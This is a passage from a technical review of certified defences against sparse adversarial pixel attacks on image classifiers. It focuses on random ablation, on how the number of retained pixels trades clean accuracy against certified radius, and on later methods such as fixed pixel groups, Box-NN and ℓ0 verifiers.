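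The mean radius gives extra weight to images that are already easy. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, showed this for Gaussian noise with two equally common classes. One classifier always returned the same label, so its votes were unanimous but it was right on only half of the inputs. The other gave the correct label 90% of the votes on every input. Their mean radii depended on the number of votes sampled:

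| Votes per input | Always the same label | 90% correct votes on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changed twice, and beyond 200 votes the useless classifier stayed ahead. Under Gaussian noise, its mean radius can grow without limit as the sample grows. Ablation prevents this because it has a maximum certifiable radius, but the mean radius still favours easy images. On MNIST with 45 retained pixels, a classifier that labels half of the images correctly with unanimous votes and the rest incorrectly has a mean radius of 5.5, while one that labels every image correctly with 75% of the votes has a mean radius of 4.

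The bias has affected how researchers train smoothed classifiers. Sun and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 they could match or beat the best published mean radii by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. At one noise level, the mean radius rose from 0.562 with ordinary noise training to 0.760, while certified accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. They recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares instead of the mean radius. This would be especially useful for ablation, where Δ depends only on d, k and r, so a reader could calculate the whole certified accuracy curve from the shares.

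Some work on text counts the altered inputs that a certificate covers. *AdaptDel* uses this count because a radius of 3 covers different sets of texts depending on whether the attacker may only substitute words or may also insert and delete them. The counts are so large that the paper gives their logarithms. Its methods increased the median count by up to 30 orders of magnitude, while the mean radius rose by a little over 50% on average.

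These two results are closer than they look. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 200-word text has about 8 × 10^32 variants with five substituted words and about 2 × 10^63 with ten, so five more substitutions add 30 orders of magnitude. The count also rises with the length of the text, so a long text can have a larger count than a short one with the same certified radius.

### Curves that combine several classifiers

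Some published curves combine results from several defences. For each radius, the researchers choose the noise level that gives the highest certified accuracy and plot that result. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, for example, the 67% clean accuracy and the 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.0 belong to different classifiers, and the first could certify nothing beyond a radius of about 0.95.

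Sun and colleagues defend such curves as a way to compare training methods, because someone who knows what size of attack to expect can choose the best setting for it. That does not help a user who must deploy one classifier against attacks of unknown size. Readers can see how much clean accuracy is given up for a guarantee only if each certified accuracy appears beside the clean accuracy of the same classifier.

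In their comparison, Jia and colleagues let Gaussian noise and the random-value method each use their best setting at every radius, while ablation had to keep one setting throughout. Ablation still did much better. At one changed pixel on ImageNet, it certified 60.2% of images even with the older estimator, compared with 33.8% for random values and 22.6% for Gaussian noise.

### Thousands of model calls per input

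Levine and Feizi's settings require 11,000 runs of the base classifier to certify one image, or 110 million for the full MNIST test set. Cohen and colleagues used 100,100 runs per image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a single graphics processor from 2018. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would have taken about 64 days. Predicting a label without certifying it takes only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 votes, though small samples lead to more abstentions.

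Newer hardware is faster, but base classifiers have also grown. Li used language models with 8 billion parameters, which limited the sample to 220 votes per input. Certifying between 120 and 168 inputs at three noise levels took one to two hours for each combination of model and dataset. At the lightest noise level, 200 unanimous votes can certify a radius of at most 0.456, which is the median Li reports for three of the six combinations. In those cases the median reflects the number of votes rather than the stability of the model. For ablation on MNIST with 45 retained pixels, 200 unanimous votes at the same 99.9% confidence could certify ten pixels but not the maximum of eleven.

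The amount of computation is also why test sets are often small. Levine and Feizi evaluated ImageNet on 400 images, and Jia and colleagues used 500. An accuracy near 60% on so few images has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points either way. Levine and Feizi report a clean accuracy of 61.0% with 1,000 retained pixels. With the same number of pixels and the same type of network, Jia and colleagues report a higher certified accuracy, 63.4% at one changed pixel. Certified accuracy should never exceed clean accuracy for one classifier on one set of images, but these results come from different images and separately trained networks, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. Comparisons on the same images, such as the one between the two estimators, are more reliable. The gain in that comparison was 3.2 points on ImageNet, or 16 of the 500 images.

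## How both accuracies change with the number of retained pixels

The main setting of a random-ablation defence is k, the number of pixels it retains. Levine and Feizi repeated their experiment with twenty values of k on MNIST, six on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. For each value, they trained a new base classifier on images that showed exactly k pixels, then measured the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy and median certified radius. Clean accuracy rose with every increase in k, while the median certified radius rose at first and then fell.

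Half of the MNIST results appear below, with the maximum certifiable radius that each k allows.

| k | Pixels hidden | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Maximum certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 779 (99.4%) | 32.32% | none | 101 |
| 10 | 774 (98.7%) | 74.90% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 764 (97.4%) | 90.29% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 754 (96.2%) | 94.68% | 7 | 17 |
| 40 | 744 (94.9%) | 96.27% | 8 | 13 |
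| 45 | 739 (94.3%) | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
| 50 | 734 (93.6%) | 97.16% | 7 | 10 |
| 60 | 724 (92.3%) | 97.78% | 7 | 8 |
| 75 | 709 (90.4%) | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 684 (87.2%) | 98.75% | 4 | 5 |

With five visible pixels, the defence labelled fewer than a third of the digits correctly, so its median certified radius is undefined. With 45 pixels, its accuracy was about 2.4 percentage points below an ordinary convolutional network's 99.1%.

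The loss is much larger on photographs. Undefended networks of the same type reached 93.02% on CIFAR-10 and 76.15% on ImageNet.

| Dataset | k | Pixels hidden | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Median certified radius | Maximum certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 999 (97.6%) | 68.41% | 24.61 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 974 (95.1%) | 74.21% | 18.81 | 7 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 949 (92.7%) | 78.25% | 14.77 | 7 | 9 |
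| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 924 (90.2%) | 80.91% | 12.11 | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 125 | 899 (87.8%) | 83.25% | 9.77 | 5 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 874 (85.4%) | 85.22% | 7.80 | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 49,676 (99.0%) | 52.75% | 23.40 | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 49,176 (98.0%) | 61.00% | 15.15 | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 48,176 (96.0%) | 62.50% | 13.65 | 11 | 17 |

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) retrained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with Levine and Feizi's published code and got similar results. Clean accuracies were within one percentage point of the originals, except at the two smallest values of k on MNIST, and median radii were within one pixel.

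### Why the radius rises and then falls

Showing more pixels has two opposing effects on the radius. The base classifier classifies more remnants correctly, so the correct label's vote share p goes up. But each changed pixel appears in more remnants, so Δ, the share of votes that the attacker can affect, goes up too.

The published medians are enough to compare the two effects. On MNIST at k = 45, the median radius is 8, so at least half of the images had a vote share above the 87.8% needed to certify eight changed pixels, and fewer than half were above the 91.4% needed for nine. The same reasoning gives a range for the median vote share at other values of k, and the table lists that range beside the share needed to certify seven changed pixels.

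| k | Share needed for seven pixels | Share that half of the images reached |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.6% | 57.5–59.8% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 74.0–76.9% |
| 45 | 84.0% | 87.8–91.4% |
| 60 | 92.9% | 92.9–97.3% |
| 75 | impossible | 95.4–100% |

Going from 20 to 30 visible pixels raised the vote share needed to certify robustness to seven altered pixels by about 7 points, but the actual vote share rose by about 17. Going from 45 to 60 raised the required share by 9 points and the actual share by only about 5, because the base classifier was already right on most ablated images. With 75 visible pixels, even a unanimous vote cannot certify robustness to seven altered pixels.

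Solving the majority condition for r puts both effects into one formula:

r < (d/k) · ln(1/(1.5 − p)).

The first factor, d/k, halves whenever k doubles. The second depends only on the vote share and grows from 0 at p = 0.5 to 0.693 at p = 1. Between k = 20 and k = 40 on MNIST, the first factor falls from 39.2 to 19.6, but the second grows about fivefold, from 0.09 to 0.45, so the radius more than doubles. Between k = 45 and k = 90, the first factor halves again, but the second starts at about 0.50 and cannot exceed 0.693. It therefore cannot double, and the radius must fall.

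The peak therefore comes where extra pixels stop improving the votes fast enough. A base classifier that recognised digits from fewer pixels would have a higher peak at a smaller k.

### The trade-off exists only above the peak

Below the peak, hiding more of the image lowers clean accuracy and also weakens the guarantee. On MNIST, reducing the number of visible pixels, k, from 40 to 20 lowered clean accuracy from 96.27% to 90.29% and the median radius from 8 to 3. On CIFAR-10, k = 75 gave the same median radius as k = 50 with 4 points more accuracy, and it gave both a larger radius and higher accuracy than k = 25. On ImageNet, k = 1,000 was better than k = 500 on both measures.

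Above the peak, retaining more pixels raises clean accuracy but lowers the median radius, and the size of the trade-off differs between datasets. On MNIST, going from 45 to 100 retained pixels adds 2 points of clean accuracy and halves the median radius from 8 to 4. On CIFAR-10, going from 75 to 150 adds 7 points and lowers the radius from 7 to 4. For someone who needs protection against only four changed pixels on CIFAR-10, retaining 150 is the better choice.

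The ImageNet figures are less certain, since Levine and Feizi tested only 400 images. The gain in clean accuracy from 1,000 to 2,000 retained pixels is only six images, which could easily be chance. The drop from 1,000 to 500 is 33 images, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Whether k or the classifier is the limit

Comparing the median radius with the maximum certifiable radius shows how to improve a guarantee. If the median is far below the maximum, the votes are limiting it, and a better base classifier or a larger k could help. If the two are equal, only a smaller k can raise the median, however good the classifier is.

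On CIFAR-10, the median number of pixels certified equals the maximum possible at k = 100, 125 and 150, so at least half of the images had votes one-sided enough to reach that maximum. At k = 25, the median is only 6 out of a possible 27. On MNIST, the median also reaches the maximum as k increases, going from 3 out of 26 at k = 20 to 6 out of 6 at k = 75. At k = 100 it is 4 out of 5, because certifying the fifth pixel requires 99.5% of the votes.

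On ImageNet the medians of 0, 16 and 11 are all well short of the maximum, mainly because many images are mislabelled rather than because votes are weak. The medians over correctly labelled images alone come close to the maximum at all three settings, including k = 2,000, where the median is 16 out of 17.

### Why ImageNet survives the loss of 98% of its pixels

The share of pixels hidden does not predict accuracy well across datasets. With around 95% of pixels hidden, clean accuracy was 96.27% on MNIST but 74.21% on CIFAR-10. With around 98% hidden, clean accuracy was 86.09% on MNIST, with a median radius of 0, and 61.00% on ImageNet, with a median radius of 16. The ImageNet figure was four-fifths of the accuracy without the defence.

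The number of visible pixels matters more than the percentage. Two per cent of an ImageNet photograph is 1,000 pixels, nearly as many as a whole CIFAR-10 image contains. They are chosen at random, but on average there is one in every seven-by-seven-pixel square, which is close enough together to show the main shapes and colours. Two per cent of an MNIST image is about 15 pixels, many of them plain background.

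Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph also tend to be alike, so a visible pixel gives some information about the hidden ones around it. Levine and Feizi say that CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, are complex but low in resolution, so each pixel carries a lot of information about the label. Consistent with this, CIFAR-10 with 75 visible pixels lost 14.77 points, nearly as much as ImageNet with 98% of its pixels hidden, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

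Random ablation does much worse on data without the repetition found in images. In a weather record, for example, the date can't be guessed from the longitude in the way that a missing pixel can be guessed from its neighbours. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried random ablation on weather records with 128 features each, using a linear model to predict the temperature to within 3°C. With 45 features visible, accuracy was 75%, compared with 86% for a linear model that saw all of them. The median certified radius was one feature, and it was no higher at any other setting they tried.

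### Counting the runner-up moves the peak

The position of the peak also depends on how the defence turns votes into a certificate. Levine and Feizi used the majority condition. Hammoudeh and Lowd certified their retrained classifiers with it and also with the method of Jia and colleagues, which compares the leading label with the runner-up. The CIFAR-10 results differ greatly when few pixels are visible. (The clean accuracies come from the runs with the runner-up method.)

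| k | Clean accuracy | Median radius, majority required | Median radius, runner-up compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 84.08% | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 80.05% | 6 | 6 |
| 75 | 78.11% | 7 | 7 |
| 50 | 72.79% | 7 | 8 |
| 25 | 68.08% | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | 64.74% | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 61.71% | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 51.84% | 0 | 3 |

With 100 or more visible pixels, the median was already at its maximum, so a better count could not raise it. With 15 visible pixels, the base classifier is often unsure, and its wrong votes are spread over many labels. Suppose the correct label gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up gets 12%. The majority condition certifies nothing, but with exact vote shares, the 33-point lead certifies robustness to twelve changed pixels.

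On MNIST, the peak moved from a median of 8 at k = 45 to a median of 10 at k = 25, with a clean accuracy of 93.09%. Levine and Feizi's peak is therefore partly a product of their certification rule. Under the majority condition, reducing k on CIFAR-10 from 75 to 15 appears to lower clean accuracy without raising the median radius. When certification compares the top class with the runner-up, the same reduction raises the median radius, but clean accuracy falls by about 2 points per pixel of radius between 4 and 7, and by about 4.5 points per pixel between 7 and 10.

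### Why the curves cross

No single k gives the highest certified accuracy at every radius, as Hammoudeh and Lowd's MNIST results with the runner-up method show.

| k | No pixels changed | 4 changed | 8 changed | 12 changed | 16 changed | 20 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.75% | 86.10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 97.78% | 88.45% | 39.75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 96.13% | 85.69% | 62.37% | 21.15% | 0 | 0 |
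| 30 | 94.47% | 82.47% | 62.32% | 36.45% | 11.20% | 0 |
| 20 | 90.07% | 76.29% | 58.26% | 39.39% | 24.36% | 12.98% |
| 10 | 74.69% | 59.11% | 44.55% | 32.87% | 23.94% | 17.91% |

The best k is 100 with no attack, 60 for four changed pixels, 40 for eight, 20 for twelve or sixteen, and 10 for twenty. A larger k gives higher clean accuracy, so its certified-accuracy curve starts higher, but the curve reaches zero sooner because the maximum certifiable radius is smaller. The curves for any two values of k must therefore cross. Jia and colleagues saw the same pattern in top-3 accuracy.

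Below the peak, hiding more pixels lowers clean accuracy and the median radius. But the curves cross, so a smaller k can still give higher certified accuracy at large distances. A defence that must withstand sixteen changed pixels needs k to be about 20, because k = 40 cannot certify any image at that distance.

The far end of these curves has little practical value, however. Hammoudeh and Lowd included a classifier that labels every image "1". It is right on 11.35% of the MNIST test set, and no attack can change its output. At 36 changed pixels, no setting of random ablation in their sweep had a higher certified accuracy.

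### Choosing k for a target radius

Because the curves cross, k should follow from the size of attack that the defence has to withstand. One way to choose it is this:

1. Fix the target radius r.
2. Rule out every k whose maximum certifiable radius is below r. The largest k that remains is slightly below 0.693 · d/r.
3. Train a base classifier for several of the remaining values, and measure clean accuracy and certified accuracy at r on validation images.
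4. Drop any k that another value beats on both.
5. Choose among the rest by how often attacks are likely, then measure both accuracies again on fresh images.

Suppose the target on CIFAR-10 is 13 changed pixels, about 1.3% of the image. The formula gives an upper limit on k of 54.6, and the exact limit is 52, so k = 75, Levine and Feizi's best setting, is too large. Hammoudeh and Lowd report results for eight of the remaining values. These results come from test images, which is adequate for an illustration.

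| k | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 13 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.79% | 26.98% |
| 25 | 68.08% | 43.10% |
| 15 | 64.74% | 46.17% |
| 10 | 61.71% | 47.54% |
| 7 | 57.83% | 46.43% |
| 5 | 51.84% | 43.08% |
| 2 | 38.70% | 33.84% |
| 1 | 19.64% | 17.96% |

The four settings below k = 10 can be ruled out, because k = 10 has higher clean and certified accuracy than any of them. Of the four that remain, k = 10 has the highest certified accuracy, but that alone is not a good reason to choose it. Reducing the number of retained pixels from 50 to 25 raises certified accuracy by 16 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 5. Reducing it from 25 to 10 raises certified accuracy by only 4.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 6.4.

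If a fraction a of the inputs comes from an attacker, average accuracy is at least

(1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × certified accuracy.

With half of the inputs under attack, the average is 55.6% for k = 25, 55.5% for k = 15 and 54.6% for k = 10. With 80% under attack, k = 10 has the highest average. An undefended network with 93.02% clean accuracy gets almost nothing right once an attacker may change 13 pixels, but k = 25 has a higher average than this network only if more than about 37% of inputs are under attack. However, the average weights all errors equally, and an attacker will usually pick the inputs where an error does the most damage.

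### Later results on images

Hammoudeh and Lowd's main contribution was their own defence, which divides the pixels into T fixed groups, each spaced regularly across the image, and trains a separate network on each group. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so changing it can affect only one of the T votes. In a second round, every network chooses between the two leading labels, so votes for other labels are not wasted. The table gives the highest clean accuracy that each method reached with at least the stated median radius, using the runner-up method for random ablation.

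| Dataset | Median radius | Random ablation | Fixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 98.75% | 98.67% |
| MNIST | 8 | 97.39% | 96.53% |
| MNIST | 10 | 93.09% | 96.06% |
| MNIST | 12 | not reached | 87.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 84.08% | 86.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 78.11% | 81.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64.74% | 74.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | not reached | 62.35% |

Fixed groups reduced the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 by 10 points at a median radius of 10. On MNIST, random ablation remained slightly better up to a radius of 8, and fixed groups helped only at larger radii.

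The gain must come from better votes, since the attacker can affect at least as many of them. With 40 groups, each network sees about 25 CIFAR-10 pixels, and ten changed pixels can affect up to 25% of the votes, compared with 22% under random ablation with k = 25. The votes are plausibly better because each network always sees the same positions and can specialise in them, whereas an ablation classifier has to cope with every possible arrangement. Spacing the pixels evenly also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 points over groups chosen at random. Part of the gain may also come from the networks, since Hammoudeh and Lowd used a different type, which reached 95.40% accuracy without a defence.

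Fixed groups also produce few enough votes to count them all, so the certificate is exact, and certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds. However, the results above required training up to 115 networks.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) replaced voting with a classifier called Box-NN, which learns a collection of "boxes" for each class. A box sets a permitted range for every pixel, and an image's distance from it is the number of pixels outside their range. Box-NN returns the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one, so the label is safe if the attacker changes fewer pixels than half the difference between the image's distance from the nearest box and its distance from the nearest box of another class. The median radius was 13 on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a set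 of clothing images, it was 22, compared with 16 for random ablation. Box-NN was less accurate than ablation at small radii, and it is hard to train on more complex images.

More recent work has tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by proving the robustness of ordinary networks. For a given image, a verifier checks whether changing any few pixels could alter a trained network's prediction. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels, so the verifier handles many sets at once. For each collection of sets, it calculates a lower bound on the correct label's lead over the other labels, and splits the collection if the bound is not above zero. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) tightened this bound. The most that changing five pixels can lower a linear function is the sum of the five largest reductions from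 single pixels, so the verifier need not allow for every pixel in the collection changing together. This made the leading verifier between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) went further that November. With five changed pixels, its verifier settled 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in an average of 75 seconds, and 85.9% on convolutional ones, in an average of 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier settled 42.5% and 61.4% respectively. These percentages refer to selected cases from 13 networks, with only ten images from CIFAR-10, so they are not certified accuracies. But the networks need no ablation, so verification itself does not reduce their clean accuracy.

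Since Levine and Feizi's paper, the best median radius for defences that vote has risen from 8 to 12 on MNIST and from 7 to 13 on CIFAR-10. Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come at clean accuracies between 62% and 75%, well below the 93% of an undefended network. Hammoudeh and Lowd, the Box-NN paper and the two papers on verification all leave out ImageNet. Levine and Feizi's sweep of three settings is still the main evidence on how k affects both accuracies on that dataset.

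## How encoding and training affect the accuracy lost

Once k is fixed, so is Δ, the share of votes that an attacker can affect. A base classifier that labels more ablated copies correctly can therefore raise both clean and certified accuracy. Its accuracy on individual ablated copies equals the correct label's average vote share over the test images. On CIFAR-10 with 75 visible pixels, each additional pixel of certified radius requires about 4 to 7 more percentage points of vote share.

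*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) replaced a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with a small vision transformer in a defence against patches. Clean accuracy rose, as did accuracy on ablated ImageNet images (by up to 12%) and certified accuracy (by 14%).

### Training on ablated images

An ordinary classifier trained on whole images tends to treat missing areas as part of the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 then labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Once a quarter of an image was missing, the network's labels were mostly unrelated to the subject. Retraining it on images with half of the patches removed made its predictions much more stable.

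Random ablation that leaves only scattered single pixels also breaks up the edges and blobs that the first layer of a convolutional network normally detects among neighbouring pixels. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on images with 90% of the values missing. The first-layer filters then put most of their weight on the central pixel, so the layer passed on scaled copies of the image instead of detecting edges.

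Levine and Feizi train the base classifier only on ablated images, with the same k as at test time. They choose new random pixel positions for each batch and, to save time, hide the same positions in every image.

Training at a single k may not be the best choice. Hosseini and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10 images with 90% of the values missing:

| Network | Values missing during training | Accuracy on one ablated copy |
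|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 90% | 75.2% |
| 56 layers | 90% | 79.4% |
| 110 layers | 90% | 81.1% |
| 110 layers | random, from 0 to 100% | 83.0% |

The 110-layer network reached 93.9% accuracy when trained and tested on whole images. Varying the amount hidden during training recovered almost 2 of the 13 points lost. It also produced one network that works at many settings, so a user can choose after training how much to hide.

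Hosseini and colleagues also trained a network to label ablated images correctly but give every label the same probability on whole images. It still reached 78.9% on ablated images, so a network can recognise an object from scattered pixels without recognising it in the whole image.

These figures are not directly comparable with Levine and Feizi's, because Hosseini and colleagues hid each colour channel separately. With 90% of the values missing, about 27% of pixels keep at least one channel. An attacker who changes a whole pixel could affect about 27% of the votes instead of 10%.

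Having to train on random ablations also limits the choice of model. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, it generally rules out gradient-boosted decision trees, which often do best on tabular data. To predict house prices to within 15%, they had to use a linear model for random ablation, which reached 67.2% accuracy with a median certified radius of one feature. Their own fixed-group defence could use trees and reached 84.6% at the same radius. The choice of model explains only part of that gap, since their defence still did better with linear models.

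### Marking a pixel as hidden

The base classifier must be able to tell a hidden pixel from a black or grey one. Levine and Feizi make this possible by doubling the number of colour channels. A shade s between 0 (black) and 1 (white) becomes the pair (s, 1 − s), while a hidden pixel becomes (0, 0).

| Pixel | First channel | Second channel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
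| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A greyscale pixel has two channels, its value and the inverse, which add up to 1. A hidden pixel is encoded as (0, 0). If distance is the sum of the absolute differences over the channels, (0, 0) is equally far from every shade, so the encoding doesn't bias the network towards treating a hidden pixel as a particular shade. A colour image has six channels, for red, green, blue and the inverse of each. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi rescaled the colours first, so the encoding of a hidden pixel was still unique but no longer equally far from every colour.

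The certificate does not depend on this encoding. Its proof requires only that a remnant with no changed pixels be the same before and after the attack, and any fixed fill value ensures this. Jia and colleagues allow the median pixel value, the mean or a special symbol. But the fill value must not depend on the hidden pixels. Filling the gaps with the average colour of the image being classified would invalidate the proof, because an attacker could alter that average by changing a pixel that the defence then hides.

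Levine and Feizi also tried filling hidden pixels with the mean value of the training images.

| Dataset | k | Encoding | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | doubled channels | 96.72% | 8 |
| MNIST | 45 | mean value | 96.27% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | doubled channels | 78.25% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | mean value | 77.71% | 7 |

The doubled channels added about half a point of clean accuracy on both datasets. This could be variation between training runs, since Hammoudeh and Lowd's retrained classifiers differed from the originals by up to a point. Levine and Feizi say the effect is small because the mean is a shade of grey that few real pixels have. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, a network can easily learn that this grey means "hidden".

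A marker matters even less when the hidden positions never change. Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence sets the pixels outside each group to 0, the same value as black, but each network can learn to ignore those positions.

### Replacing pixels with random values

Accuracy falls much further when the classifier cannot distinguish original pixels from random replacements, as in the method of Lee and colleagues. Levine and Feizi calculated how much information this method loses in an ImageNet-sized image, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 8-bit colour values.

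For a fair comparison, they made the two certificates equally demanding. If the random-value method keeps one value in ten, certifying one changed value takes 59.6% of the votes. With the same vote share, ablation can certify one changed value while keeping 14,521 values, or 9.6% of the total. Each of these provides its full 8 bits, so an ablated copy contains

8 × 14,521 = 116,168 bits

of information about the original.

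Under the random-value method, a classifier that knew which values were real would get 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 bits per position on average. Not knowing costs about 0.46 bits of that. The exact total is

150,528 × (8 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 · log₂(0.9/255)) ≈ 50,590 bits.

The ablated copy therefore contains more than twice as much information, although it keeps slightly fewer of the original values. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that all possible images are equally likely, which is far from true of photographs. In a photograph, a network can often spot a random value because it differs from its neighbours.

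Ablation also had the larger measured radius. On MNIST, the random-value method certified 52.4% of images against four changed pixels and 35.7% against five, so its median radius was 4, compared with 8 for ablation. The random-value method also had an easier task because it used black-and-white images, whereas Levine and Feizi's radius for ablation covers a change to any shade.

On ImageNet, the median image was certified against changes to one colour value with the random-value method and to 16 whole pixels with ablation. Lee and colleagues certified 53.8% of images against one changed value, 39.4% against two and 33.8% against three, which is how many values repainting a single pixel can change.

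Ablation did better than random replacement, even though ablation has a maximum certifiable radius. Random replacement, like Gaussian noise, has no such maximum, but in practice its votes were too divided for this to help.

### Memorised training images

On CIFAR-10, the base classifier did far better on its training images than on new ones. Levine and Feizi used ResNet18, an 18-layer network, for their certificates and also trained the larger ResNet50 for comparison.

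| k | ResNet18, training images | ResNet18, test images | ResNet50, test images | Vote with ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83.16% | 57.72% | 57.58% | 68.41% |
| 50 | 96.63% | 68.29% | 69.45% | 74.21% |
| 75 | 99.33% | 74.08% | 75.22% | 78.25% |
| 100 | 99.76% | 77.88% | 79.54% | 80.91% |
| 125 | 99.91% | 80.48% | 81.83% | 83.25% |
| 150 | 99.95% | 83.16% | 84.43% | 85.22% |

With 75 visible pixels, accuracy was 99.3% on training images and 74.1% on test images. Levine and Feizi did not expect this gap, because the network was never shown a whole image and almost certainly never shown the same selection of pixels from an image twice, as there are roughly 10¹¹⁵ ways to choose 75 pixels from 1,024. But training went through the images 400 times, so each pixel of an image was visible about 29 times on average. The network could gradually learn what each training image looked like and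 then recognise it from a few pixels.

The 99.3% therefore doesn't show that 75 pixels are enough to identify the object in a new photograph, but it suggests that lack of capacity was not the main problem. The larger network, ResNet50, helped only a little. It was slightly worse with 25 visible pixels and 1.1 to 1.7 points better at the other settings. With 75 visible pixels, its gain of 1.1 points is about a quarter of the vote share needed to raise a certified radius from 7 to 8. Levine and Feizi did not calculate certificates for ResNet50, because running it on 10,000 ablated copies of every image would have taken too much computation.

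### How much the vote recovers

Voting corrects errors that depend on which pixels are visible. It reduced the error rate from 42.3% to 31.6% with 25 visible pixels, removing a quarter of the base classifier's errors, but only from 16.8% to 14.8% with 150, removing about an eighth. When more pixels are visible, the network mostly gives different remnants of the same image the same label, so most of the remaining errors come from images that it gets wrong almost every time.

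Taking more votes would recover little more clean accuracy. Levine and Feizi already used 10,000 votes per image, and the smoothed classifier abstained on only 0.53% of images at k = 150 and 1.76% at k = 25. Recovering most of the remaining loss would require a better base classifier or a larger k.

Voting also improves certified accuracy less than clean accuracy, because a correct label that wins with 40% of the votes still fails the majority condition. A better base classifier can raise that share, but counting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of it.

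### Filling in the hidden pixels first

A defence can also use inpainting to reconstruct the missing parts of an image, then give the result to an ordinary classifier. The certificate still holds if the reconstruction uses only the visible pixels, because the inpainting model and the classifier then act together as the base classifier. ME-Net also filled in missing pixels, but without a certificate.

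Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, measured the effect of inpainting on the related task of segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a scene, for example as road, building or sky. They made five masked copies of each image, each showing different columns, and certified a pixel's label if all five copies agreed. A patch covering 0.5% of the image could affect at most two copies, leaving a majority of three unaffected.

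One test ran an ordinary segmentation model on 200 images without retraining it. The model's score on unattacked images is the mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, divided by the total area they cover and averaged over classes.

| Treatment of hidden areas | Score on unattacked images | Pixels correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.10% | 18.59% |
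| Weaker inpainting model (GIN) | 5.46% | 32.08% |
| Stronger inpainting model (ZITS) | 19.09% | 47.05% |

Better inpainting raised both figures, but even with the stronger inpainting model, the score was only half of the 38.56% the segmentation model achieved on the same images without the defence. Yatsura and colleagues compared ZITS with another strong inpainting model, LaMa, using a different segmentation model. The certified shares were almost the same, at 46.22% and 45.95%, so further improvements in inpainting may bring smaller gains.

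Inpainting may help less in image classification, where the model does not have to label the hidden pixels. The comparison also used a model that had not been trained on masked images, so it does not show that inpainting works better than training on ablated images.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) applies the same idea to Gaussian noise. A diffusion model trained to remove noise from images cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. If the diffusion model removes noise very well, the classifier should be nearly as accurate on the denoised copies as on clean images.

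There appears to be no comparable test of certified accuracy for scattered single pixels. Inpainting could work well with them, since Yatsura and colleagues note that reconstruction is easier when the visible parts are spread evenly over the image. An inpainting model trained on other photographs might also reduce the overfitting seen on CIFAR-10.

### Starting from a model trained on masked images

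A masked autoencoder learns from unlabelled images by hiding parts of them and reconstructing what is missing, so it is trained on incomplete images before it learns any labels. In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie used one as the starting point for a defence against patches. Their defence's certified accuracy on ImageNet was about 2% higher than that of the best earlier method, which also used a vision transformer, at every patch size they tested.

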